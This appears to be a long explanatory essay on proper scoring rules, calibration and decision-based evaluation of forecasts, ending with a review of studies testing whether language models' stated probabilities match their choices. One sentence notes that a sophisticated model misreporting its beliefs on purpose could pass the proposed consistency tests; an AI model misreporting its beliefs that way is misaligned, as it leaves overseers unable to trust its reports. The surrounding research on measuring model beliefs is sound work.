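*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a game. Omega chooses which of two unrelated yes-or-no questions to ask the player. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, and Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and what the player will say. The player can refuse to bet, or answer and win 1.1 if right and lose 1 if wrong.

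Bob is a Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he will be right. He expects to gain 0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose. The worst case of any bet is a loss, so she refuses to play.

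Bob could also have protected himself by giving some credence to the possibility that Omega predicts his answers. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to work out how Omega chooses, but she would give up 0.05 per round if Omega really picked questions at random.

Considering the worst case can also make an agent more timid than a Bayesian. Suppose the agent's set of possible environments includes one where any deviation from a certain policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. The worst case of deviating is then 0, so the agent will never deviate as long as the policy guarantees a reward above 0. It will behave this way even if a Bayesian would give that environment a credence of one in a million and ignore it. To avoid this, a designer has to decide which environments are too far-fetched to include, and the evidence may not settle that any better than it settles the choice of a prior.

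## How to evaluate a probabilistic predictor

We can compare a predictor's predictions with what happens, whatever prior it starts from. There are many ways to do this, and they can rank the same two forecasters differently. Which one makes sense depends on the decisions people will base on the forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast by the decisions it leads to

Suppose a user treats a forecast $q$ as their own credence and takes the Bayes-optimal action for it, $a^*(q)$. If the outcome is $y$, the user loses $L(y,a^*(q))$. We can charge this loss to the forecast:

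$$S(q,y)=L(y,a^*(q)).$$

The result is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters always expect the lowest penalty from reporting their actual credence. If a forecaster's credence is $p$, reporting $p$ leads the user to the action with the lowest expected loss under $p$. Reporting $q$ instead leads to some action that can't have a lower expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[L(y,a^*(q))]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[L(y,a^*(p))].$$

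In the treatment example, with losses of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.7 for reporting 0.3 and 2.7 for reporting 0.05. Reporting 0.9 has the same expected penalty as reporting 0.3, because both lead to treatment. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since a strictly proper score gives every dishonest report a higher expected penalty than the honest one.

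Every proper scoring rule also comes from some decision problem. In that problem, the user's only decision is which number to write down, and the loss is that number's score. Because the rule is proper, writing down the forecast itself is Bayes-optimal, so the user's loss equals the forecast's score under the original rule. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use this argument to show that a scoring rule is proper if and only if some decision problem produces it. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives the same proof and calls it "somewhat trivial".

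Writing down a number is an artificial decision, but for yes-or-no events we can also build scores out of more realistic ones. Consider a user who acts when the forecast is at least $t$, and who loses $1-t$ for a miss and $t$ for a false alarm. The physician is such a user, with $t=0.1$ and all losses multiplied by ten. Let $L_t(q,y)$ be this user's loss from acting on $q$. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses a formula of Schervish's that writes a proper score as a weighted total of such losses:

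$$S(q,y)=\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(q,y)\,dt.$$

For the Brier score, $w(t)$ is 2 for every threshold. If it rains, only users with thresholds above $q$ lose, and their losses total $\int_q^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-q)^2$. If it stays dry, only users with thresholds below $q$ lose, and their losses total $\int_0^q 2t\,dt=q^2$.

Choosing the Brier score therefore means caring equally about users with every threshold. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$, so it gives about 25 times as much weight to a user with a threshold of 0.01 as to one with a threshold of 0.5. The weights express whose decisions matter to us, so we can't find the right ones by studying the weather, which affects the score only through the outcomes.

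A tester can also use the formula to estimate a forecaster's Brier score without learning the forecasts. For each event, the tester picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1, asks only whether the forecast is at least $t$, and records twice the loss of a user with that threshold. The average of these values approaches the Brier score as the number of events grows.

### The score a forecaster expects and the score they get

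Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives a 0.9 chance on 50 days, 28 of which are rainy, and a 0.1 chance on the other 50, 2 of which are rainy.

Each forecaster can work out an expected score before seeing the weather. By the forecaster's own credence, a forecast of $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$. A therefore expects 0.21, and gets 0.21. B expects 0.09, since $0.9\times0.1$ is the same for both forecasts, but gets

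$$\frac{28(0.01)+22(0.81)+2(0.81)+48(0.01)}{100}=0.202.$$

We can't rank forecasters by the scores they expect, because those scores depend only on how confident their forecasts are. A forecaster who is certain of every day's outcome expects a perfect score of 0, however often they are wrong.

A large gap between the expected and realised scores suggests that something is wrong with the forecasts, but forecasts can also be badly wrong without producing a gap. If it rains with frequency $f$ on the days with forecast $q$, the gap on those days is $(f-q)(1-2q)$, which is zero when $q$ is 0.5. Someone who says 0.5 every day expects a score of 0.25 and gets it, however often it rains.

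B could try to blame bad luck. *The calibration question* proposes that a subjectivist can reasonably do this, but must weigh that explanation against a sense of how inadequate their knowledge is. If B thinks the days are independent, B expects rain on about 45 of the days with a forecast of 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 2. The actual number, 28, is eight standard deviations lower, so luck is a poor explanation. B expects rain on 5 of the other days and it rains on 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

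### Calibration error and refinement

B has a slightly better Brier score than A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is not. We can see why by splitting the score into two parts. On the days with forecast $q$, if it rains with frequency $f$, the average Brier score is

$$f(1-q)^2+(1-f)q^2=(q-f)^2+f(1-f).$$

The first term, averaged over all the days, is the calibration error. The second, averaged the same way, is the refinement, which is the score the forecaster would have got by saying $f$ instead of $q$. Low refinement is good because it means the forecaster has separated rainy days from dry ones.

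| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Realised Brier score | 0.21 | 0.202 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0596 |
| Refinement | 0.21 | 0.1424 |
| Realised logarithmic score | 0.611 | 0.633 |

It rains on 56% of the days when B forecasts 0.9 and on 4% of the days when B forecasts 0.1. B is overconfident but can tell rainier days from drier ones. Replacing B's 0.9 with 0.56 and its 0.1 with 0.04 would give a score of 0.1424. A gives every day the same forecast, so no such correction could improve on 0.21.

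Choosing the better-calibrated forecaster would therefore mean choosing the one who can't distinguish between days. But the last row of the table shows that B isn't better by every proper score. On 24 days, B gave a probability of only 0.1 to what happened, and the logarithmic score penalizes this more heavily than the Brier score does. B's lead in Brier score also has a standard error of about 0.04, five times the lead, so a hundred days are too few to show that B would score better again.

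Users can prefer different forecasters for the same reason that different scores rank them differently. Suppose getting wet and carrying an umbrella needlessly each have a loss of 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A's users never take an umbrella and lose 0.30 a day, while B's users lose 0.24. Now suppose getting wet has a loss of 3 and carrying an umbrella needlessly has a loss of 7, which raises the threshold to 0.7. A's users then lose 0.90 a day and B's lose 1.60. B is better for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.56, and A for thresholds between 0.56 and 0.9. Outside that range, both forecasters lead to the same actions.

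Foster and Hart show that every proper score splits into calibration error and refinement in a similar way. They replace squared distance with the extra expected penalty for reporting one probability when another is true. For example, B's logarithmic score of 0.633 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.206 and a refinement of 0.427.

Two forecasters' ranking can depend on the score even when both are perfectly calibrated. In an example from the same paper, one forecaster says 0.2 on five days and 0.8 on the other five. Another says 0.5 on six days and is certain and correct on the other four. The second has the lower Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first does better on the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. A user with a threshold of 0.5 makes two mistakes with the first forecaster and three with the second. A user with the physician's losses should prefer the second,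 which gives a total loss of 3 instead of 5.

The split also depends on how we group the forecasts. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, each day is its own group and $f$ is always 0 or 1. Refinement is then a perfect 0, and the whole score counts as calibration error. To avoid this, evaluators usually group similar forecasts, which makes the split approximate.

### What calibration gives a user

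As Simeone proved, a user who knows only a calibrated forecast can't do better than to act on it as stated, because each action's average loss equals the loss the user would calculate from the forecast. This holds for any loss function, which is why calibration appeals to people who supply forecasts to many users.

Foster and Hart also show that calibration error, measured with the user's own losses, equals the amount the user could have saved by responding to each forecast in the best way. On the 50 days with a forecast of 0.9, B's user with the threshold of 0.7 takes an umbrella and loses 154 in total, but would have lost only 84 by leaving it at home. Saving that 70 would cut the average daily loss by 0.70, from 1.60 to 0.90, the same as with A. The user with a threshold of 0.5 could have saved nothing, because taking an umbrella is best whether the chance of rain is 0.9 or 0.56.

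The guarantee no longer holds once the user knows something besides the forecast. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated forecasters.

| | First third of days | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second forecaster | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from the other two. Since the second forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of the days in the first third. Since the first forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 1/3 of the days in the first and middle thirds combined. The rain in the first third already accounts for all of those days, so it never rains in the middle third.

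Suppose there are 90 days and the user should prepare for rain when its probability is above 1/2. A user who follows either forecaster alone makes 30 mistakes, and a user who uses both makes 20. Averaging the two forecasts would lose some of this information, since the average for the middle third of days is 1/3, although it never rains on those days.

Most pairs of calibrated forecasts don't fully determine the probabilities. In those cases, Guo and colleagues look for the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff over all the probabilities consistent with both forecasters being calibrated. They show that this policy guarantees at least the payoff of following the better forecaster.

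In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman argues that people who describe calibration as sufficient for good decisions overlook the assumption that the user has only the forecast. Under that assumption, and if we judge decisions by their average result, the claim is close to a tautology. But organisations often keep a human expert involved because they hope the expert has information that the model lacks. A doctor who talks to a patient, for instance, may notice things that are hard to record as data.

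Hullman also points out that doctors may have to defend a decision about one patient, whereas calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Calibrated forecasters can give the same patient very different probabilities. For instance, a forecaster who assigns every patient the average risk is calibrated, but that doesn't justify a doctor's decision to ignore an obvious symptom.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes the same problem in machine learning. A classifier typically reduces its information about a case to a single number. Developers can recalibrate that number, but they can't recover the discarded information, and calibration checks won't reveal the loss. Combining several models, by contrast, may improve the overall score while making calibration worse.

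Even a calibrated and informative forecast may not change what anyone does. A reader commenting on Hullman's post recommends testing this by randomly assigning some decision-makers to use the model and others to work as usual. The reader cites such a trial of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system cut the median time before patients received antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and slightly reduced deaths.

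### Seidenfeld's criticism

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld makes a more basic objection to calibration, arguing that it fails as a standard in both the long run and the short run, for different reasons.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback on outcomes is certain of being calibrated in the long run. Two forecasters who disagree about everything can each be certain of their own calibration, so the prospect of long-run calibration is no reason to prefer one set of coherent credences to another.

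In the short run, calibration error is an improper score, so a forecaster can expect to reduce it by being dishonest. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in rain on Monday and 0.1 in rain on Tuesday, and treats the days as independent. If the forecaster reports these numbers, each day forms its own group, and the expected squared calibration error is 0.09. Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.5 for both days. With probability 0.82, exactly one day is rainy and the error is zero. Otherwise it is 0.25. The expected error is therefore 0.045, half as much, although the forecasts are now useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella. The Brier score removes this incentive, because reporting 0.5 raises its expected value from 0.09 to 0.25.

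Seidenfeld also warns against using a survey to correct someone's probabilities without considering how the questions are connected. Suppose an analyst gives each of 50 shares a 70% chance of rising this year. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so perhaps 45 rise in a good year and 15 in a bad one. A client who sees 15 rise may start reading the analyst's 70% as 30%, but that result mostly reflects the year's market.

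The long-run objection applies to choosing between forecasters before the outcomes are known. Afterwards, a record can count heavily against one of them, as B's does. But the short-run objection means we shouldn't reward forecasters for calibration alone, even when we have their records.

### Forecast skill and decision skill

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether a standard score can be used to pick the better of two weather models for particular decisions. One model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. The other, ArchesWeatherGen, is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For each forecast in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, they took 50 simulated outcomes from each model, chose the action with the lowest average loss over that model's outcomes,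 and calculated the action's loss in the weather that followed.

Their standard score was the continuous ranked probability score. For temperature, it adds up the Brier scores for the question "will it be at most $z$ degrees?" over every value of $z$. It counts errors at all temperatures, but a farmer worried about frost needs accurate probabilities only near the temperature that kills plants.

In the frost task, a farmer in Europe decides whether to protect plants that die below some temperature between −4 and 4 °C. The two models had similar standard scores for forecasts 15 days ahead. Using the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower than using the other model for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for sensitive plants. In a similar task about protecting people from heat, the machine-learning model's ten-day forecasts reduced costs by up to 9%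 when the danger began at very high temperatures.

A third task produced only small differences. A wind-farm operator had to promise an amount of power in advance and pay a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the models' ranking changed less in this task because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the standard score does.

These are the largest differences among many versions of each task. Raeth and Ludwig chose the cost functions themselves because they couldn't find any published ones, and they checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather. The results are better evidence that rankings depend on the task than that a particular farmer should switch models.

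Raeth and Ludwig also took the absolute difference between the cost expected under each forecast and the actual cost. This is a poor measure of calibration because even a perfect forecaster would have a gap. If a patient's true probability of disease is 0.3 and the physician treats, the expected loss is 0.7 and the actual loss is 0 or 1, so the difference averages 0.42. The gap can also disappear regardless of calibration. When forecasts were very uncertain, the best choice was often to switch the turbines off at a small fixed cost, so the expected and actual costs were equal whatever the wind did.

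### Fitting a score to a decision

An evaluator who knows the decision can calculate its losses directly, as Raeth and Ludwig did, but repeating this for every new model may take a lot of time or computation. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull propose learning a score that takes less computation and gives similar results (*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, 2025).

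Shahroudi and colleagues start with the continuous ranked probability score and train a neural network to stretch some parts of the outcome scale and compress others. Errors then count for more in the stretched parts. The network applies the same stretching to the forecast and the outcome, so the true distribution still has the best expected score. They prove that the only further change to the score itself that keeps it proper is multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

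The paper's main test uses real data on tuna prices. Each month, a seafood distributor decides how much tuna to buy before knowing demand, and pays to store whatever it doesn't sell. Suppose a ton costs 10, sells for 20 and costs 5 to store if unsold. One more ton earns 10 if there is demand for it and loses 15 if there isn't, so the distributor should keep buying until the probability that demand is no higher than its stock reaches 0.4. An error in the forecast matters only if it changes how much the distributor buys.

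We can't score a forecast by the distributor's expected profit under it, for the same reason that we couldn't rank A and B by their expected Brier scores. Shahroudi and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the distributor's actual profit. They measure how well the ranking by score agrees with the ranking by actual profit, on a scale from −1 to 1. On new data, this agreement rose from −0.22 to 0.70 in one part of the dataset and from 0.51 to 0.79 in the other.

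In the first part, the standard score tended to rank forecasts in the wrong order. The learned score is much better but imperfect, partly because it doesn't use the month's prices, which affect how much the distributor should buy. It also requires past data on forecasts and profits, and may fail if those data aren't representative.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Forecasters often have to give probabilities for many outcomes at once, such as a list of possible diagnoses. Full calibration is then hard, because the data it requires can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) studies how a cautious user should act when a forecaster meets only a weaker condition. The user considers every set of true frequencies consistent with that condition and chooses the policy whose worst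 case is best.

Suppose we know only that forecasts are right on average within certain ranges, for example that it rains on 30% of the days with forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4. A cautious user should then treat every forecast in that range as 0.3.

Decision calibration is enough for the cautious user to act on the forecasts as stated. It requires that, for each action, the average forecast across the cases in which the forecast recommends that action matches the frequency of the event. The user's average loss then equals the loss calculated from the forecasts, whatever errors remain. Any other policy would do no better if the forecasts were exactly right, which is possible, so no other policy has a better worst case.

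This guarantee is weaker than that of full calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on 50 days and 0.4 on another 50, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 never takes an umbrella. If it rains on 60% of the first group and never on the second, the average forecast and the overall frequency of rain are both 0.3, so decision calibration holds. The user loses 0.30 a day, as expected, but someone who studied the record would take an umbrella whenever the forecast was 0.2 and lose only 0.20 a day.

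Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious approach on forecasts of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. They trained a neural network to minimise squared error, which makes its errors roughly uncorrelated with its forecasts. They then derived the cautious policy from that property alone. In the rental task, the user chose one of three staffing levels.

| Average utility | Acting on the forecast | Cautious policy |
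|---|---|---|
| Rentals, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Rentals, worst case for acting on the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| House prices, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| House prices, worst case for acting on the forecast | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution reduces performance by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and improves it by 5% to 7% in the worst case. The researchers constructed those worst cases mathematically, so the experiment doesn't show how often a user would need the protection.

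### Correcting a forecaster without losing refinement

B's forecasts would be more useful if someone corrected their calibration while still separating wetter days from drier ones. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". Their simplest method replaces each of B's forecasts with the frequency of rain so far on days when B gave that forecast. If B uses only two forecast values, the method's Brier score after 10,000 days is at most about 0.002 above B's refinement, whatever the weather, even if an opponent chooses it.

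This works for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for a user with a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate and B gives the same forecast every day. A user with a threshold of 0.5 can then be wrong every day, whereas always taking an umbrella would be wrong only half the time.

Foster and Hart prove that if a method's calibration error tends to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score. In the long run, no user with bounded losses could then gain by treating a forecast as some other probability. Comparisons of refinement, however, can depend on the score, since the Brier and spherical scores rank the two calibrated forecasters in opposite orders.

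Their stronger method keeps B's refinement under every bounded proper score. It runs a separate randomised calibration procedure for each of B's forecast values, so the new forecasts are calibrated even among days when B gave the same forecast. A user who has the new forecasts can ignore B's without losing anything in the long run, whatever decision they face. The method could also include a second forecaster or a doctor's own assessment. This would solve the problem of the user who has further information, provided the forecaster gets that information first.

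However, each extra source divides the past data into smaller groups. Ten forecasters who each use ten different values can produce ten billion combinations, most of which would never occur twice.

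## Testing belief and choice separately in language models

A language model's decision can turn out badly because its probability estimate was wrong or because it acted badly on a good estimate. Researchers can look for each fault by asking the model for both a probability and a decision about the same case. They can ask in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other, which is hard to arrange with a person.

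In studies from 2025 and 2026, the strongest models mostly chose in line with the probabilities they stated, but some of those probabilities were far too high. In some cases, a model's choices were better or worse than its stated probabilities.

### Contracts that punish failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to write short computer programs. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned 1 dollar and an incorrect one cost 1 dollar. The model could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

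The tasks came from two lists, 271 that every model in the original group could solve and 193 that none of them could. Each of the 512 sequences had nine contracts and a different pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, covering every possible pattern. The chance of success was therefore 50% at every step, whatever had happened before. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would earn zero on average, while one that could predict its own success perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract.

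All the models were overconfident, and after eight contracts their average estimate was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

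These models earned more because they accepted fewer tasks; their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones hardly improved. The average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts 98% of solvable tasks and 90% of unsolvable ones earns $0.04 per contract. If it then accepts only 70% and 30%, it earns $0.20, even if it ranks the tasks exactly as before.

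To find out whether the choices made sense given the estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far. In each group, they looked for the estimate that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked backwards to a utility function $u$. A model with earnings $w$ whose estimate is exactly at the threshold $p$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

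$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

For example, if the threshold were 0.7 at the start, losing a dollar would lower utility 7/3 times as much as winning one would raise it. Every model's utility rose with its profit, as it should, and every model was risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high.

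Risk aversion also explains why a small drop in confidence could have a large effect. If a model's threshold is 0.8 and most of its estimates fall from 0.85 to 0.75, it will switch from accepting most contracts to declining most, even though it is still overconfident.

This was a lenient test of rationality. The researchers fitted the thresholds and utilities to the same choices they were trying to explain, and a threshold of zero would perfectly fit a model that accepted every contract. The models also gave the estimate and then the decision in a single reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. The result might not hold for a model that gives the two answers separately.

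Newer models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they took any action, to predict whether they would complete tasks in a computer terminal. On the harder of two benchmarks, average predicted success exceeded actual success by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident.

Clear evidence also shows that language models make bad choices that no belief can justify. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven open-weight models could answer a question alone or give up points to consult an expert whose accuracy they knew. All seven kept asking for help even when the points lost guaranteed a lower score. Asking can't raise a model's score in that case, however low the model's opinion of its own ability. In a version where the expert was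 another model, letting an external rule choose between the two answers raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question.

### Splitting regret in two

A method from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measures both faults on the same scale. Let $p$ be the true probability, $q$ the probability the model states and $a$ the action it takes. Let $a_p$ and $a_q$ be the best actions according to $p$ and $q$, and let $L(a,p)$ be the true expected loss of action $a$. Then

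$$\underbrace{L(a,p)-L(a_p,p)}_{\text{total regret}}=\underbrace{L(a_q,p)-L(a_p,p)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(a,p)-L(a_q,p)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated probability. The optimisation residual is the extra loss from acting differently.

In the treatment example, suppose the true probability of disease is 0.3. Treating then has an expected loss of 0.7, and withholding treatment has an expected loss of 2.7.

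| Stated probability | Action it implies | Action taken | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Withhold | Withhold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Withhold | Treat | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | Treat | Withhold | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | Treat | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual in the second row is negative because the model's choice does better than the optimal choice by its stated probability. The model may have chosen using a more accurate estimate than the one it stated, or two mistakes may have cancelled out. Either way, the patient gets the right treatment, but the action isn't Bayes-optimal by the stated probability.

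A large error in belief may not show up in a single decision, since a stated probability of 0.9 would also have no belief loss in the treatment example. Sun and colleagues therefore use nine pairs of losses, including the one in that example. Each pair adds up to 10, and the thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.9. The average belief loss over all nine is about 0.33 for a stated probability of 0.05 and about 2.33 for 0.9.

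Their benchmark shows a model a table of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and asks about a new case. The researchers built the tables, so they know the true probabilities. They ask for the probability and for each decision in separate conversations. When they could reason before answering, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had zero regret with no features or only one, but five features were harder. The results table gives some of the results, with each regret divided by the largest possible regret.

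| Model | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Reasoning improved GPT-5.5's choices but not its probabilities. To see why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probabilities, without the data, and asked it only to choose. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action those probabilities implied, so the small residual in the table probably means that it used a slightly different estimate when deciding. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 88% of the time, which looks more like difficulty with choosing.

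Some models' choices aren't consistent with any single probability estimate. As the threshold for acting rises, a model with a fixed estimate should switch once, from acting to not acting. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always followed this pattern, but Qwen 3.6 did so in fewer than half of the cases with five features.

The size of the belief loss also depends on which probability counts as true. In these tables, the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features a case has, but the models aren't told this. If a new case has the first and third features, a model might reasonably look only at past cases with exactly those two. Sun and colleagues recalculated the results using the frequencies among exact matches as the true probabilities. GPT-5.5's total regret with medium reasoning then fell from 0.021 to about zero, so its belief loss came almost entirely from a different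 assumption about the data rather than a mistake in reasoning.

### Better choices without better stated beliefs

Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in four ways. In one task, the model decided whether to issue a hail warning for the Denver area. The weather came from a statistical model designed by experts, so the true probabilities were again known. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the regret, where negative numbers are improvements.

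| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, decision asked separately | Total regret, probability stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that fit them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Rewarding good decisions reduced regret the most but barely improved the stated probabilities. The model's decisions agreed with its stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often than before. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, most of the reduction in regret disappeared, presumably because it then based its decision on its own poor estimate.

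Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action, without forming a belief. Training may instead have improved an estimate that the model uses but doesn't report. To choose well at nine different thresholds, a model has to switch from acting to not acting near the true probability, so its choices must contain much of the information that an accurate probability would. In a similar medical task, the model trained on decisions also did better when it had a third option, deferring the decision, which it had never seen in training. This is easier to explain if it had learned something general about how likely the disease was. But the experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its only direct measure of belief is the model's stated probability.

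Better probabilities don't guarantee better choices. In the weather task, the choices of the model trained only on probabilities improved a lot when it stated the probability first, but only slightly when it didn't. The same training made the choices of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, worse. Even when that model stated its probability first, its total regret rose by 0.042 while its belief loss fell by 0.053.

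### Is the stated probability the model's belief?

We can blame a model's bad decision on its beliefs only if the probability it states reflects those beliefs. A model might state a probability when asked and then decide on some other basis.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two tests. The first is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.2 probability of disease, and 20 of them have it. The model treats 50 of the patients, of whom 15 are sick, and leaves the other 50 untreated, of whom 5 are sick. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions use information about who is sick that the probability leaves out. So 0.2 can't be the model's belief about every patient.

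An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass this test. A second test therefore checks whether the model's choices shift towards actions that are more useful when the disease is present as its stated probability of disease rises.

Neither test requires the researchers to know the model's preferences. This matters because an observer who can choose both the beliefs and the preferences can explain almost any behaviour. Yamin and colleagues allow any utility function that depends only on the action and on whether the patient is sick. It can't depend on the evidence, such as the patient's age, because then any pattern of choices would pass.

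They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model setup and diagnosis failed the first test. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing GPT-5's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% with high reasoning and 6% with minimal reasoning. For Llama-4 Scout, the reduction was 15%. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't solve the problem.

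The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six others were compatible with no shift at some point in the range, and only Llama-4 Scout's choices about children with fever clearly moved the wrong way.

A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing doesn't prove the model holds those beliefs. A sophisticated model that misreported its beliefs on purpose could also pass.

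A single number stated by a model may also be a noisy measurement of its belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore ask 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something is and 13 that ask for a decision. The cases involve screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They look for a single hidden number that explains all the answers, inferring it from one set of answers and using it to predict the others.

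The tests covered nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together, so it was a good measurement of whatever guided their choices. It was much less informative for weaker models.

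Weaker models' choices also depended on how the decision was described. For an agent that cares only about the average result, an instruction to act if the probability is at least 1/3 is equivalent to a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. Many models needed a higher probability to accept the bet. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B had a related problem when told to answer only above a given confidence threshold. It gave its own confidence too little weight, so an extra percentage point of confidence made up for a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

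A model's belief can also change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. If a researcher asks for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, the two answers may rest on different beliefs, even if the model acts sensibly on each belief. This could account for some of the mismatches that Sun and Yamin and their colleagues found.

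*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied language models moving around simple grid worlds described in text. Judging by their reports and internal activity, the models often had more reliable information about their situation than their behaviour reflected.

### Do the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability?

Researchers can check whether a language model's probabilities are coherent without knowing any outcomes or asking for any decisions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. They asked whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

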